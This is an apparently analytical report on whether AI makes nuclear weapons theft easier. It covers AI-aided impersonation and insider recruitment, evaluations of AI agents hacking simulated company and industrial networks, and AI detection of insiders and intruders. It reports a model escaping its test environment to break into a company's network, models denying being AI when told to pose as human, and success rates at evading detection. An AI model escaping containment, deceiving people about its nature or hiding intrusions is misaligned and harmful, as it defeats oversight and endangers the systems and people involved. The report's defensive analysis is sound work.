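Contractors offer an easier way in than the officers who sign for weapons. A site expects technicians to visit, and a supplier's office may have much weaker security than the site. AI could imitate the supplier's usual style in the kind of false work order that the IAEA Bulletin warned about, and answer questions about it convincingly. But where technicians are not allowed to open protection equipment alone, someone who used a false work order to get through the gate should still have another person watching them.

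An attacker who steals an employee's email password can read how colleagues phrase their requests and then deceive them from a genuine address, so the usual advice to check the sender would not help. The attacker would still have to break into better protected networks to reach the alarms or the inventory, with or without AI.

False orders are hardest to check in an emergency. Telephone lines may be down, the person who normally confirms an order may be out of reach, and waiting could be dangerous. After Incirlik's Turkish commander was detained in 2016, staff there could reasonably have wondered whose orders were valid.

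In such confusion, an impostor would probably find it easier to delay the guards than to obtain a weapon. Even a short delay could be enough. In the earlier invented example, once a hacker had disabled two alarms, a two-minute delay in the guards' arrival cut the probability of timely detection from 0.92 to 0.19. A convincing voice could delay them that long by sending them to the wrong building. But a strange call on a quiet night could also thwart the thief by putting everyone on alert.

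Recruitment of insiders is the most serious of these dangers, because insiders have often taken part in nuclear thefts. An insider already has a valid badge and a familiar face, so checks meant to catch strangers do not help. AI could let a small group approach many employees at once and keep talking to those who answered. This could help a thief more than a cloned voice would, though recruitment is slow and any employee contacted might report it.

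### Countermeasures and their limits

The FBI advises the public to verify a caller's identity by finding the person's number independently and calling back, and to agree on a secret word with relatives. It also lists small flaws that may reveal a fake, but concedes that AI-generated content is often difficult to identify. A site should therefore rely on call-backs and code words rather than on people's ability to recognize a fake voice.

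A call-back fails if the thief has altered the telephone list or if the person who answers is an accomplice. It also takes time, and staff who have made many calls without catching an impostor may start skipping it. Authentication codes have similar weaknesses, since people have to store, distribute and replace them, and an insider may have access to them. A base can prepare for emergencies by deciding who may give orders if the commander is unreachable and what staff should do if they cannot confirm an order. Leaving the weapon where it is would usually be safest, unless the building is on fire.

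AI can also screen messages. Heiding and colleagues had a commercial language model examine 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. It recognised about 97% of the phishing emails and flagged none of the legitimate ones. Eighteen emails are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a filter that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate emails would still have about a one in twenty chance of letting all 18 through. At an office that receives 1,000 legitimate emails a day, such a filter would stop about 150 of them. In the experiment by Czybik and colleagues, the university's existing filters flagged only one of 3,949 emails. Language models might do much better, though an attacker could test emails on the same model before sending them.

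Slow manipulation is harder to screen for. Gressel and colleagues ran simulated romance scams through three companies' safety filters, which correctly identified none of them because each message was friendly and harmless in itself. Asking whether the other person is an AI does not help much either. When the researchers told models from three leading companies to pose as human, the models denied being AI every time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and companies may have tightened their rules since.

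Reducing public information would make guards and officials harder to research and coerce, but the Pentagon has little control over what others collect and sell. A US rule of January 2025 restricts bulk sales of sensitive data to certain countries, but officials told GAO that it does not stop sales to foreign buyers elsewhere. The Pentagon also cannot order relatives of its personnel to stop posting photographs. GAO found that nine of the ten defence organisations it examined did not train staff consistently on these risks, and that eight had not assessed them in all the required areas. The Pentagon fully accepted 11 of GAO's 12 recommendations and partly accepted the other.

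Staff also need to be able to report a suspicious friendship or a threat early. The reliability programmes depend partly on people volunteering this information between evaluations, since insider-threat software may not detect anything unusual in a private chat on a personal phone. If a guard expects to lose certification for admitting to an embarrassing online relationship, he may keep quiet, which gives the recruiter a secret to use against him. Managers can reduce the consequences of reporting, but they cannot promise that everyone who has been in contact with a spy will be allowed to keep guarding weapons.

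Although everyone in the larger phishing experiment had had security training, a tenth of them clicked on an AI-written email. BIFOLD advises assuming that attackers will eventually take over some accounts, and limiting the damage in advance. For a weapons store, that means no email account, phone call or single person's word should be enough to open a door or move a weapon.

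## How much of the hacking can AI do?

AI could help a thief deceive employees, and AI agents, which are programs that plan a task and carry it out over many steps, can also break into computers. Between 2014 and 2016, Caylor, as well as Boulanin and Ogilvie-White, doubted that terrorists could manage a sophisticated cyberattack on nuclear weapons. Their doubt about terrorists' skill now looks weak, because by December 2026 the best AI models could do expert hacking for a few hundred dollars. But the public tests involved simulated companies and industrial equipment, which differ from a weapons store.

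### Breaking into a simulated company

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks and tests whether advanced AI models can take them over without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for its hardest network so far, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs that it completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the newer model needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older one. The newer model may still fail sometimes, since a model with a success rate of only 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

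AISI had not planted a way in, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed the design. The models therefore had to find weaknesses that the builders did not know about. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its simulated networks before.

The results in April 2026 were much weaker, even though the target was easier. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a small, poorly defended company network with a 32-step route to full control, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the same model later managed 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

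| Simulated network | AI model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly defended company | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Weakly defended company | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| Industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Hardened company | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
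| Hardened company | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Hardened company | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year. Claude Mythos Preview and another model then exceeded the trend.

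The hardened network was still easier to hack than a real one in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold in the network would. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it.

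The absence of a security team matters most for a nuclear site, where operators staff the alarm station day and night. But the people who watch the computers may work shorter hours than the guards, as they did at the Canadian company in the 2023 exercise. A 15-hour hack could start after the office closes and finish before it opens.

AISI describes its results as a lower bound on what AI can do, partly because models tend to do better when testers let them run for longer. The older GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time.

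### Industrial control systems

Alarm and door-control networks are operational technology, so tests on industrial equipment are more relevant to them than tests on office networks. One AISI test is a seven-step attack on a control system in a simulated industrial network, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In April, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete the attack. AISI cautioned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck on the network's office computers.

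The newer version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The result predates both Astra models, so it probably understates what AI could do by December. On the other hand, the network had no defenders, and the model started with access to it.

AI models achieved more in later tests by Booz Allen, an American defence contractor. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that they met every objective in eight scenarios in the company's isolated laboratory. In one case they got from a compromised computer at the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. The models worked out how to use unfamiliar systems, adapted when blocked, and moved physical equipment. Booz Allen sells cyber defence to the US government, so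 it has a commercial reason to stress the threat, but its findings are consistent with AISI's.

*Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes a report on tests in which Anthropic's Claude helped develop attacks on individual industrial controllers of a kind that water utilities use.

These results bear on an old disagreement about which attackers AI would help. CSET's *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, an earlier study from a Georgetown University research centre, expected one use of AI, modelling an industrial process, to make good attackers better without helping weaker ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* concludes nearly the opposite about today's agents. But CSET was considering a tool that a specialist would have to build and interpret, whereas an agent does much of the specialist's work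 itself. RAND's conclusion is the more worrying one for theft, because a gang planning a raid is more likely to have gunmen than control engineers.

An attacker who suppresses an alarm has to keep the rest of the system looking normal to operators who use it every day, whereas an attacker who only wants to move equipment can succeed even if everyone notices. None of the industrial tests described here measured the ability to hide an attack this way.

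### Hacking outside the laboratory

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which AI had done most of the hacking. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls it the first large-scale campaign of its kind and says it marked a shift from AI that assists hackers to AI that does the hacking, with humans stepping in only at critical decision points. The hackers were after information, which is also the first thing someone trying to steal a nuclear weapon would need.

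In July 2026 a model escaped from its test environment and broke into the working network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Booz Allen says the model found previously unknown flaws by itself. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer, but mostly by more basic means, such as using exposed passwords.

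Attackers have adopted AI quickly. On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were combining software written for security testers with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency said the attackers exploited no new weaknesses.

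Three weeks earlier, British officials had said that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws software companies were finding. Both statements can be true, because AI can produce more attacks on old, neglected flaws while most of the newly found ones go unused.

NCSC's *Cyber chief*, published in November, forecast AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in Britain within two years. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The FBI's warning doesn't show that the British forecast was too cautious, because a campaign can target a power station without taking control of it.

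The office networks of nuclear agencies fit this pattern better than alarm systems do. They connect to the internet, and the Energy Department's inspector general keeps finding known but unrepaired flaws in them. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, predicts that autonomous attacks will be "highly opportunistic" and exploit years of neglect. Such attacks succeed where defences are weak, but someone who wants a nuclear weapon has only a few possible targets, and those are likely to be better defended than most organisations. AI may therefore increase the theft of documents about nuclear sites well before it affects the sites themselves.

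### When could a thief have this without a company's safeguards?

OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its risk scale. OpenAI defines this as the ability to develop working attacks on many hardened, critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. AISI said its results supported the rating.

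OpenAI therefore restricts what the public can do with the model. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also monitors risky accounts and reserves a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra for approved security specialists. These measures make long hacking projects harder because a user would have to get past them repeatedly without losing the account.

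Such controls don't work on open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run privately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared them with closed models, which people can use only through the company that owns them. The best open model AISI tested, released in June 2026, matched closed models that were 4 to 7 months older. In 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. Safeguards hardly hindered AISI's testing. A full attempt to hack a simulated network with the best open model cost an estimated $46.

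Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). That is at the upper end of AISI's range.

A lag of four to seven months gives a rough forecast. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so an equally capable open model would arrive between August and November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which suggests that an open model able to take over the hardened network would arrive between March and June 2027. Epoch AI's estimate would narrow that to May or June.

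These dates assume that the makers of open models can keep up with closed ones. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether they will repeat the unusually large jump that closed models made in April. They might decide not to release such a model, or a government might stop them. But a group may not have to wait if it can buy illegally resold access to a closed model or get one from a hostile state.

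Nuclear security changes far more slowly than AI, as NNSA's delays with operational technology showed. A site that reviews its design basis threat every few years could easily be planning for hackers whose AI is several generations out of date. Planners would be safer assuming that any group able to mount an armed raid can also obtain expert hacking ability, and focusing on the parts of a theft that AI does not make easier.

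### What AI leaves to the thief

AISI's models started inside the network they were attacking, and Booz Allen's started with a compromised computer at the network's edge. At a site with a real air gap, a person or an object has to cross the gap first, and AI can't do that.

The alarm system is also likely to be unusual and secret. Booz Allen's tests weaken Caylor's argument that unfamiliar controls are a protection, since the models quickly learned to operate equipment that was new to them. However, they learned by trying things and seeing what happened, and experiments were also central to the Astra models' success. An attacker outside an isolated network may get no response, and so would not find out that the hack had failed until the raid was under way.

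AI's ability to avoid detection seems to have improved least. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52% of tests of evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its success rate in simulated network attacks was 100%, up from 94% for the older model. As a simplified example, if a hack required five separate actions that monitoring might detect, and the model had a 52% chance of hiding each one, it would hide all five only about 4% of the time.

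Irregular also reports that GPT-6 Astra failed against fully hardened targets, although the same model beat AISI's hardened network every time. The extra starting access that AISI gave it by mistake may explain part of the difference. The two organisations may also mean different things by "hardened". AISI plans to separate these possibilities by testing the next version of its network from one starting point outside it and another inside.

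Thieves would also have to time the hack to match the raid. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes, and half of its runs took more than 15 hours, so thieves could not rely on starting the hack when the raid began. They would have to finish it beforehand and keep control until they were ready. If the site had a 5% chance each week of discovering the intrusion, the thieves would have a 60% chance of still having control after ten weeks. AISI did not test whether a model could keep its access.

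AI might also help to plan the raid, but the guards and barriers would be the same as before.

### If an insider helps

An insider could solve the first two problems, because an employee with authorised access is already inside the air gap and may know how the alarm system works.

An example with invented numbers shows how much difference AI might make. Suppose a thief has a 50% chance each of reaching the network, understanding the system, staying undiscovered and timing the hack correctly. If all four go well, the raid has a 10% chance of success. Suppose also that AI raises the chance that the thief's team has enough hacking skill from 10% to 90%, and that an insider guarantees that they reach the network and understand the system.

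| Help available (invented numbers) | Chance that the whole plan works |
|---|---|
| Neither AI nor an insider | 0.06% |
| AI only | 0.6% |
| Insider only | 0.25% |
| AI and an insider | 2.3% |

AI makes the plan nine times as likely to work, with or without the insider. Even with both AI and the insider, the thieves would fail about 98% of the time. If better monitoring cut their chance of staying undiscovered from 50% to 10%, their chance of success with both would fall from 2.3% to 0.45%. Defenders could therefore cancel most of AI's benefit to the thieves without preventing its use.

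Help from AI and help from an insider overlap, though the example treats them as separate. A hacking agent would add little for a technician who could already switch off a sensor by hand, but it could supply the skill that an employee with access and little technical knowledge lacks. This widens the group of employees a site has to worry about. Rules against working alone on protection equipment apply to both kinds of insider, however capable the AI is.

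An insider also brings new risks for the thieves. The employee may change sides, make mistakes or misunderstand what the AI needs to know. If the AI's plan fails on the real equipment, someone has to go back and try again, and each extra visit gives colleagues another chance to notice.

### Finding and repairing flaws first

Defenders can use the same models to look for weaknesses before attackers do. NCSC head Richard Horne said in November 2026 that AI was helping people find and fix flaws "faster than ever". *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Horne as saying that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that developers of the Linux operating system's core had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

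Drew Breunig argues that defenders who want a secure system have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers will, because AISI's models kept finding more as testers spent more. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), who drew attention to the argument, says this creates a strong incentive to pay for security reviews. A government could easily outspend a gang, since 1,000 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at $168 each would cost $168,000, about 0.1 per cent of Y-12's yearly security budget at the time of the 2012 break-in.

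It also has an advantage over most companies, because it can examine its own designs and equipment while keeping them from the attacker. AI could do some of the work that outside researchers would do if secrecy didn't keep them away, without anyone publishing the results.

However, restrictions on using AI with classified information make it difficult to use the best models on secret designs. An agency could avoid part of the problem by running an open-weight model on its own isolated computers, so that no data goes back to the developer. The defenders' model would then be several months behind the best, but a thief working without AI companies' safeguards would probably be using a similar one.

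Finding a flaw is also much easier than repairing one in equipment that has to keep working. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reports in an analysis of what Claude Mythos means for industrial plants that the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws, some as old as 27 years. It also reports that the time attackers need to turn a flaw into a working attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to less than a day in 2026. The group considers an emergency plan of 45 to 90 days ambitious but workable for ordinary company software.

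After the AISI result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install security patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. An isolated alarm system is already cut off from the internet, but patching it within hours is much harder because staff have to check each update and carry it in. If a site did this every three months, a newly published flaw would stay unpatched for 45 days on average. The air gap makes that delay less risky than it would be for a public website.

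Faster discovery of flaws could make a site less secure if it can't install repairs quickly. If AI finds 200 flaws in a product and the supplier publishes repairs for all of them, attackers can study the repairs to learn what the flaws were while the site is still running the old version. Suppliers could reduce this danger by giving sensitive sites the repairs before publishing them, though each early recipient could leak them.

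Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September 2026 that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers, so attacks would probably grow faster than automated defence. At a weapons store, one reason is that an attacker may not care if an AI agent crashes a computer, but the site cannot let an agent experiment on the alarms protecting a weapon. The site needs a separate copy of the system for testing, which costs money and has to match the real equipment closely enough for the results to be useful.

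IAPS wants policymakers to include operational technology in programmes that use AI to find flaws. A programme for protection systems would have to pay for repairs as well as the search. If equipment is too old to repair, the site would need to replace it or rely more on guards and barriers.

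## Can AI detect insiders and intruders at nuclear sites?

An insider can carry out a cyberattack across an air gap, and AI can supply the technical skill the insider lacks. But AI can also help defenders by detecting unusual staff behaviour and identifying which alarms guards should check. So far it has worked much better for alarms, partly because testers can create examples of intrusion by sending many people across a boundary, but have no similar way to create examples of real insider betrayal for AI to learn from.

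### The Energy Department's insider programme

The Energy Department set up its Insider Threat Program in 2014 to bring together what its offices know about employees, contractors and trusted visitors. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023) found that, more than eight years later, the department had not put seven required measures in place. By then, independent reviewers had made nearly 50 findings and recommendations, and the department was not formally tracking what it did about them.

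Some of the gaps were basic. The department did not ensure that employees learned to recognise and report a possible insider threat. The programme's senior official worked in the security office, while the counterintelligence office, which reports separately to the secretary of energy, controlled the analysis of incidents. The budget set aside no money for the contractor-run weapons sites to carry out their part of the programme.

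A central office, the Analysis and Referral Center, does the analysis. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department’s Insider Threat Analysis and Referral Center* (2023), it combines information from counterintelligence, security, personnel and law enforcement sources, among others. In December 2024 the department revised its rules and placed the centre under the programme's senior official. It also gave the working groups at each site fourteen detailed responsibilities in place of four vague ones.

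By May 2026 GAO had closed five of its seven recommendations. The department had not yet finished developing a way to track reviewers' findings, and GAO was waiting to see what staff and money the programme would get. Tracking and resources matter for AI too, because a software warning is useless unless somebody has the time and authority to follow it up.

### Learning what is normal

Most insider-detection software learns a normal pattern from past records and flags departures from it, rather than looking for treachery directly. These records include badge records of who opened which door and when, computer records of logins and file transfers, and work records of shifts and maintenance orders.

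In an invented example, an employee arrives at 8:00 on average, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. An 8:30 arrival is three standard deviations from her average. If her arrival times follow a bell curve, she will be at least that early or late on only 0.27% of days. But at a site with 10,000 such employees, about 27 people a day would stand out by chance.

Looking at several records together reduces this problem. A technician in a building at midnight is unusual unless there is an urgent maintenance order for that building. Neural networks, programs that adjust many internal numbers until they fit the data, can learn such combinations without anyone writing a rule for each one.

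Sandia and the University of Texas at Austin tried using AI to detect insiders at the university's research reactor. They installed commercial neural network software, which collected 13,653 access-control records and 694 intrusion-sensor records over three months. The records showed regular patterns of work. *Preliminary Results From Invoking Artificial Neural Networks To Measure Insider Threat Mitigation* describes how the researchers then tested the approach against three insider scenarios, including an attempt to gain access out of hours.

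The researchers concentrated on the collective behaviour of people at the facility. *Results from Invoking Artificial Neural Networks to Measure Insider Threat Detection* (Williams, Bays and colleagues) argues that this helps to separate malicious intent from natural changes in how an organisation works. If a whole team starts arriving at six, the most likely explanation is a new schedule. *A New Approach to Insider Threat Detection & Mitigation* (Williams, Abbott and colleagues, 2024), a presentation given in Vienna, proposes the method for other facilities where a security failure would have serious consequences.

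The study shows that a working reactor has a pattern regular enough for software to learn. But three scenarios can't establish how many insiders the software would miss, and three months at a teaching laboratory are a poor basis for predicting how often it would wrongly flag people at a weapons plant with thousands of staff. The scenarios also involved fairly conspicuous acts, and an insider who only used normal access during normal hours would be much harder to notice.

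Other research has relied on simulated data. Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025) reviewed the field for NNSA's international security office in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat*. They cite a study in which software classified events in a computer model of a research reactor with 99% accuracy. That study looked for signs that someone was misusing the reactor to help make weapons, not for theft. They also report that the IAEA uses machine learning to generate artificial nuclear material records, which it gives to outside researchers and uses for training. These records are useful for practice because they are realistic but contain no real secrets. However, success with them does not show that software would find a real thief.

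Software that looks for suspicious transactions in material records may help most at plants that handle bulk material, where small thefts are easy to miss. It is less useful for complete weapons, which have serial numbers.

The US government's reformed security clearance system already relies on a simpler form of automated checks on people to pick up problems that arise during employment. However, none of these studies describes a weapons site that uses AI to monitor its staff's daily behavior.

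Specialists at the US laboratories want better tools. In *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security*, Baweja, Jain and Evans (2025) gathered the views of 15 experts, many of whom made insider detection a high priority. Some pointed out the limits of relying mainly on badge records and camera footage, and cited the 2014 sabotage at Doel 4, a Belgian reactor. Some thought language models could search logs and emails for signs of an insider, while one saw "no clear use case" for them yet. Models have improved a great deal since then, but there are still few known insider cases to train them on.

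### Why most flags would be wrong

Malicious insiders are so rare that even an accurate detector would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose two of a site's 10,000 staff are malicious, and a detector catches 90% of malicious staff and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On average, it would flag 1.8 malicious staff and about 100 innocent people, so about one flag in 57 would be correct.

Overall accuracy does not show this problem. The detector classifies 99% of the staff correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would classify 99.98% correctly while catching no insiders.

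A second check can help a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the table, the second check also catches 90% of insiders and wrongly flags 1% of innocent people when it is independent. In the last row, it is not independent and wrongly flags half of the innocent people whom the first check flagged.

| Method (invented numbers) | Insiders flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
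|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 1.8 | 100 | 1.8% |
| One check, with false positives cut to 0.1% | 1.8 | 10 | 15% |
| Two independent checks | 1.6 | 1 | 62% |
| Two checks that share half their mistakes | 1.6 | 50 | 3% |

Adding the second check raises the chance of missing an insider from 10% to 19%. The two checks are also hard to make independent. An employee who works odd hours because a child is ill will look unusual in both badge and login records, so a program that analyzes logins may raise the same false alarm as one that analyzes badge records. A supervisor who knows about the child is a much better second check.

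Cutting false positives helps more than catching more insiders. If the detector caught every insider but still wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, only 2% of its flags would be right.

How often the software screens staff also matters. If it wrongly flagged a random 1% of staff every working day, about 92% of innocent employees would be flagged at least once in 250 working days. A site would have to limit how often it screens people or set a far stricter threshold for daily alerts.

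Investigating 100 people once might be feasible. At two days each, it would take one investigator 200 working days, which is a small effort for a good chance of finding someone who might help to steal a nuclear weapon. Repeating it every month would take nearly ten investigators. The larger burden would fall on the innocent people, some of whom might lose access to their work during the investigation. In most years a site may have no malicious insider, in which case every flag would be false.

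Baweja and colleagues conclude that AI should never be used to predict who will become an insider. They would let it supply information to trained evaluators, who would make the decision. This is sensible, but the two uses are hard to separate in practice, because a list of staff ranked by how unusual they are can easily become a list of suspects.

### Rare examples and slow changes

With so few known cases, developers have little to train a detector on and even less to test it with. Software can instead learn normal behaviour, which every site has plenty of, and flag departures from it. But unusual behaviour is mostly harmless, and a careful insider may behave normally. Developers can also stage insider acts, as at the Texas reactor, or simulate them, but this only tests whether the software detects acts the developers thought of.

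Slow changes are hard to detect for a different reason. Software that keeps updating its baseline for normal behavior will treat a gradual change as normal. If an employee leaves five minutes later each week, each week looks much like the last, but after a year she is leaving more than four hours later. Software with a fixed baseline would flag her, but it would also flag everyone whose job had changed.

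A site can compare each person's current behavior with their recent behavior, with their behavior during an older, fixed period, and with that of colleagues who do the same work. A change in one person's behavior is more informative than a change across the whole group. Comparisons with colleagues work poorly for people with unique jobs, though, and these may well include the few who maintain an alarm system.

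### What monitoring does to staff

Staff who expect software to count all unusual behaviour against them may be less willing to volunteer the information that the reliability programmes depend on. The site could then lose that information and rely instead on the software, which is a poor substitute.

Baweja and colleagues warn that monitoring may wrongly flag cultural differences or neurodivergent behaviour, and that a system meant to detect alcohol or drug use may mistake illness for intoxication. A manager could also use the records to harass or punish someone. Their remedies include telling staff about the monitoring, collecting only the data that security needs, having several people review each alert, and involving medical staff when a health problem might explain an alert.

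Guards and technicians at weapons sites already accept searches, medical evaluations and inquiries into their private lives, so they may object less than office workers would. But they agreed to those checks under known rules, and automated monitoring can easily spread beyond its original purpose. Once a site has the data, it can use them for something else with little effort, such as tracking the length of lunch breaks. Monitoring rooms and doors rather than named people would avoid part of the problem. A supervisor alerted that somebody had opened a cabinet without a work order would know what to check, and nobody would first have to rank the whole staff by suspicion.

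### Telling an intruder from the rain

Software can detect intruders at a site's boundary more easily than it can detect insiders. Crossing the boundary without permission is visibly wrong, and testers can repeat the crossing as often as they like. The main difficulty is nuisance alarms, which have harmless causes such as rain, wind or animals. Such alarms may have made the guards at Y-12 complacent.

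Combining two sensors can reduce nuisance alarms. Suppose a radar and a camera each detect 95% of intruders, and each has a 1% chance of a nuisance alarm in any minute, or about 14 a day. If the two are independent and both must agree to raise an alarm, nuisance alarms fall to about one a week, but detection falls to 90%. If either sensor is enough, detection rises to 99.75%, but there are almost 29 nuisance alarms a day.

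Sandia and a partner company developed software called Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA) to get more of both advantages. It follows each sensor's detections over time and uses machine learning and statistical tracking to judge whether they form a purposeful path, as they would for a person crossing a boundary but not for a bush moving in the wind. It also determines when sensors must agree and when one is enough. The sensors need different weaknesses, because combining two that both react to rain would achieve much less.

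*Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA)* (Russell, 2023) and *Performance of DMA Fused Radar and Video* (Russell, 2021) report the following results. The detection requirements come from the Energy Department.

| Test | Intruders detected | Nuisance alarms from the separate sensors | Nuisance alarms from the combined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary with two fences, six months in 2015 | Exceeded requirements | More than 150,000 | 1 |
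| Open desert, 28 hours | 140 of 140 | About 158,600 | 0 |
| Reactor beside water, 61 hours in 2022 | Exceeded requirements, except for runners | Thousands | None from weather or waves, too many from wildlife |
| Another reactor, 15 days in 2022 | Exceeded requirements where the radar had a clear view | Thousands | Fewer than one a day |

The six-month test is the most impressive because it lasted through different kinds of weather. The desert test is good evidence about detection but weak evidence about nuisance alarms. A system that averaged one nuisance alarm a day would have about a 31% chance of producing none in 28 hours. Russell said it was too early to give a nuisance alarm rate. One camera was probably faulty or on an unstable tower, which inflated the number of alarms the software had to reject.

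The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommends that a civil reactor's boundary system detect at least 90% of intruders, with 95% confidence, and produce no more than one nuisance alarm per zone per day (Horowitz, 2026, *Topical Report for DMA*). A system can meet the detection standard by detecting all of 30 test crossings. One that detected only 90% of intruders would pass that test about 4% of the time. In desert tests, people crossed 35 times by each of four methods (walking, running, crawling on hands and knees, and crawling flat), and the system detected every crossing.

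Even at the recommended limit, nearly every alarm would be harmless, and the share of real intruders among alarms would probably be even smaller than the share of real insiders among flagged employees. But an operator with a working camera can check an alarm quickly, while checking an employee may take days and damage a career. This is probably the main reason to expect AI to be more useful for detecting intruders than insiders.

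*Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors* (Russell, 2026) reports that the software again exceeded the Energy Department's requirements in a later series of 576 tests at a mock-up of a small reactor site. The slides also report 95 drone test flights, in which DMA combined each of three radars with a sensor that detects drones' radio signals.

| Radar | Drones detected by radar alone | Drones detected by the combination | Daily nuisance alarms, radar alone | Daily nuisance alarms, combination |
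|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 23% | 42% | 60 | 2 |
| Second | 54% | 67% | 509 | 4 |
| Third | 80% | 88% | 33 | 2 |

The radio sensor alone detected 25% of the drones and produced no nuisance alarms. If its detections were independent of the radars', counting a detection by either sensor would give detection rates of about 42%, 66% and 85%, close to what the combinations achieved. Most of the gain in detection therefore seems to come from the extra sensor, while the software's contribution was to keep nuisance alarms so low. The weakest combination still missed more than half of the drones.

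These are the developers' own results, and most of the test intruders crossed in a few standard ways. After seeing the results in July 2024, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted to know whether someone could deliberately evade the software. Russell (2025), in *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm*, therefore proposed tests in which several agencies would try to get through undetected. Sandia expected to complete that assessment in June 2026 and to have a commercial version of the software by September 2028.

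### Trials at military bases

The Pentagon has tried commercial AI for video analysis, though not at a known nuclear weapons store. In September 2024 it tested software on existing cameras and drones at an Army depot in Kentucky (Shinego, 2024, *Defense Department tests AI software, advances to improve physical security posture*). The software is meant to detect intruders, weapons and abnormal behaviour. The project leader reported a detection probability above 96% and "significantly" fewer false alarms, but gave no false-alarm figure. The detection probability is hard to judge without one, because a system that raised an alarm at everything would also detect every intruder.

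Drew Walter, then the Pentagon official responsible for nuclear matters, thought the software's most vital use could be protecting nuclear weapons in the department's care. The group running the test is responsible for the physical security of both nuclear and conventional forces, so this use was a serious possibility. Humans would still make the final decision about a threat.

More recent projects cover military sites in general. The US Army's *AI-Propelled Security* describes adding intrusion detection and weapon identification to the cameras and other sensors at the Army's industrial sites. *US Air Force seeks ‘rapidly deployable’ drone swarms for base security* (Peck, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Air Force was looking for swarms of AI-controlled drones that it could deploy quickly to guard bases. *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized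 incursions surge* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in December officials wanted to field software, still a prototype, that analyses drone incursions across the US military.

None of these projects confirms that AI was being used to guard a nuclear weapons store in 2025 or 2026. The Air Force had planned to bring DMA into its own security programme as early as 2021, so it may have gone further than it has announced. A government would have good reason not to publish which stores use such software, because the information could help a thief.

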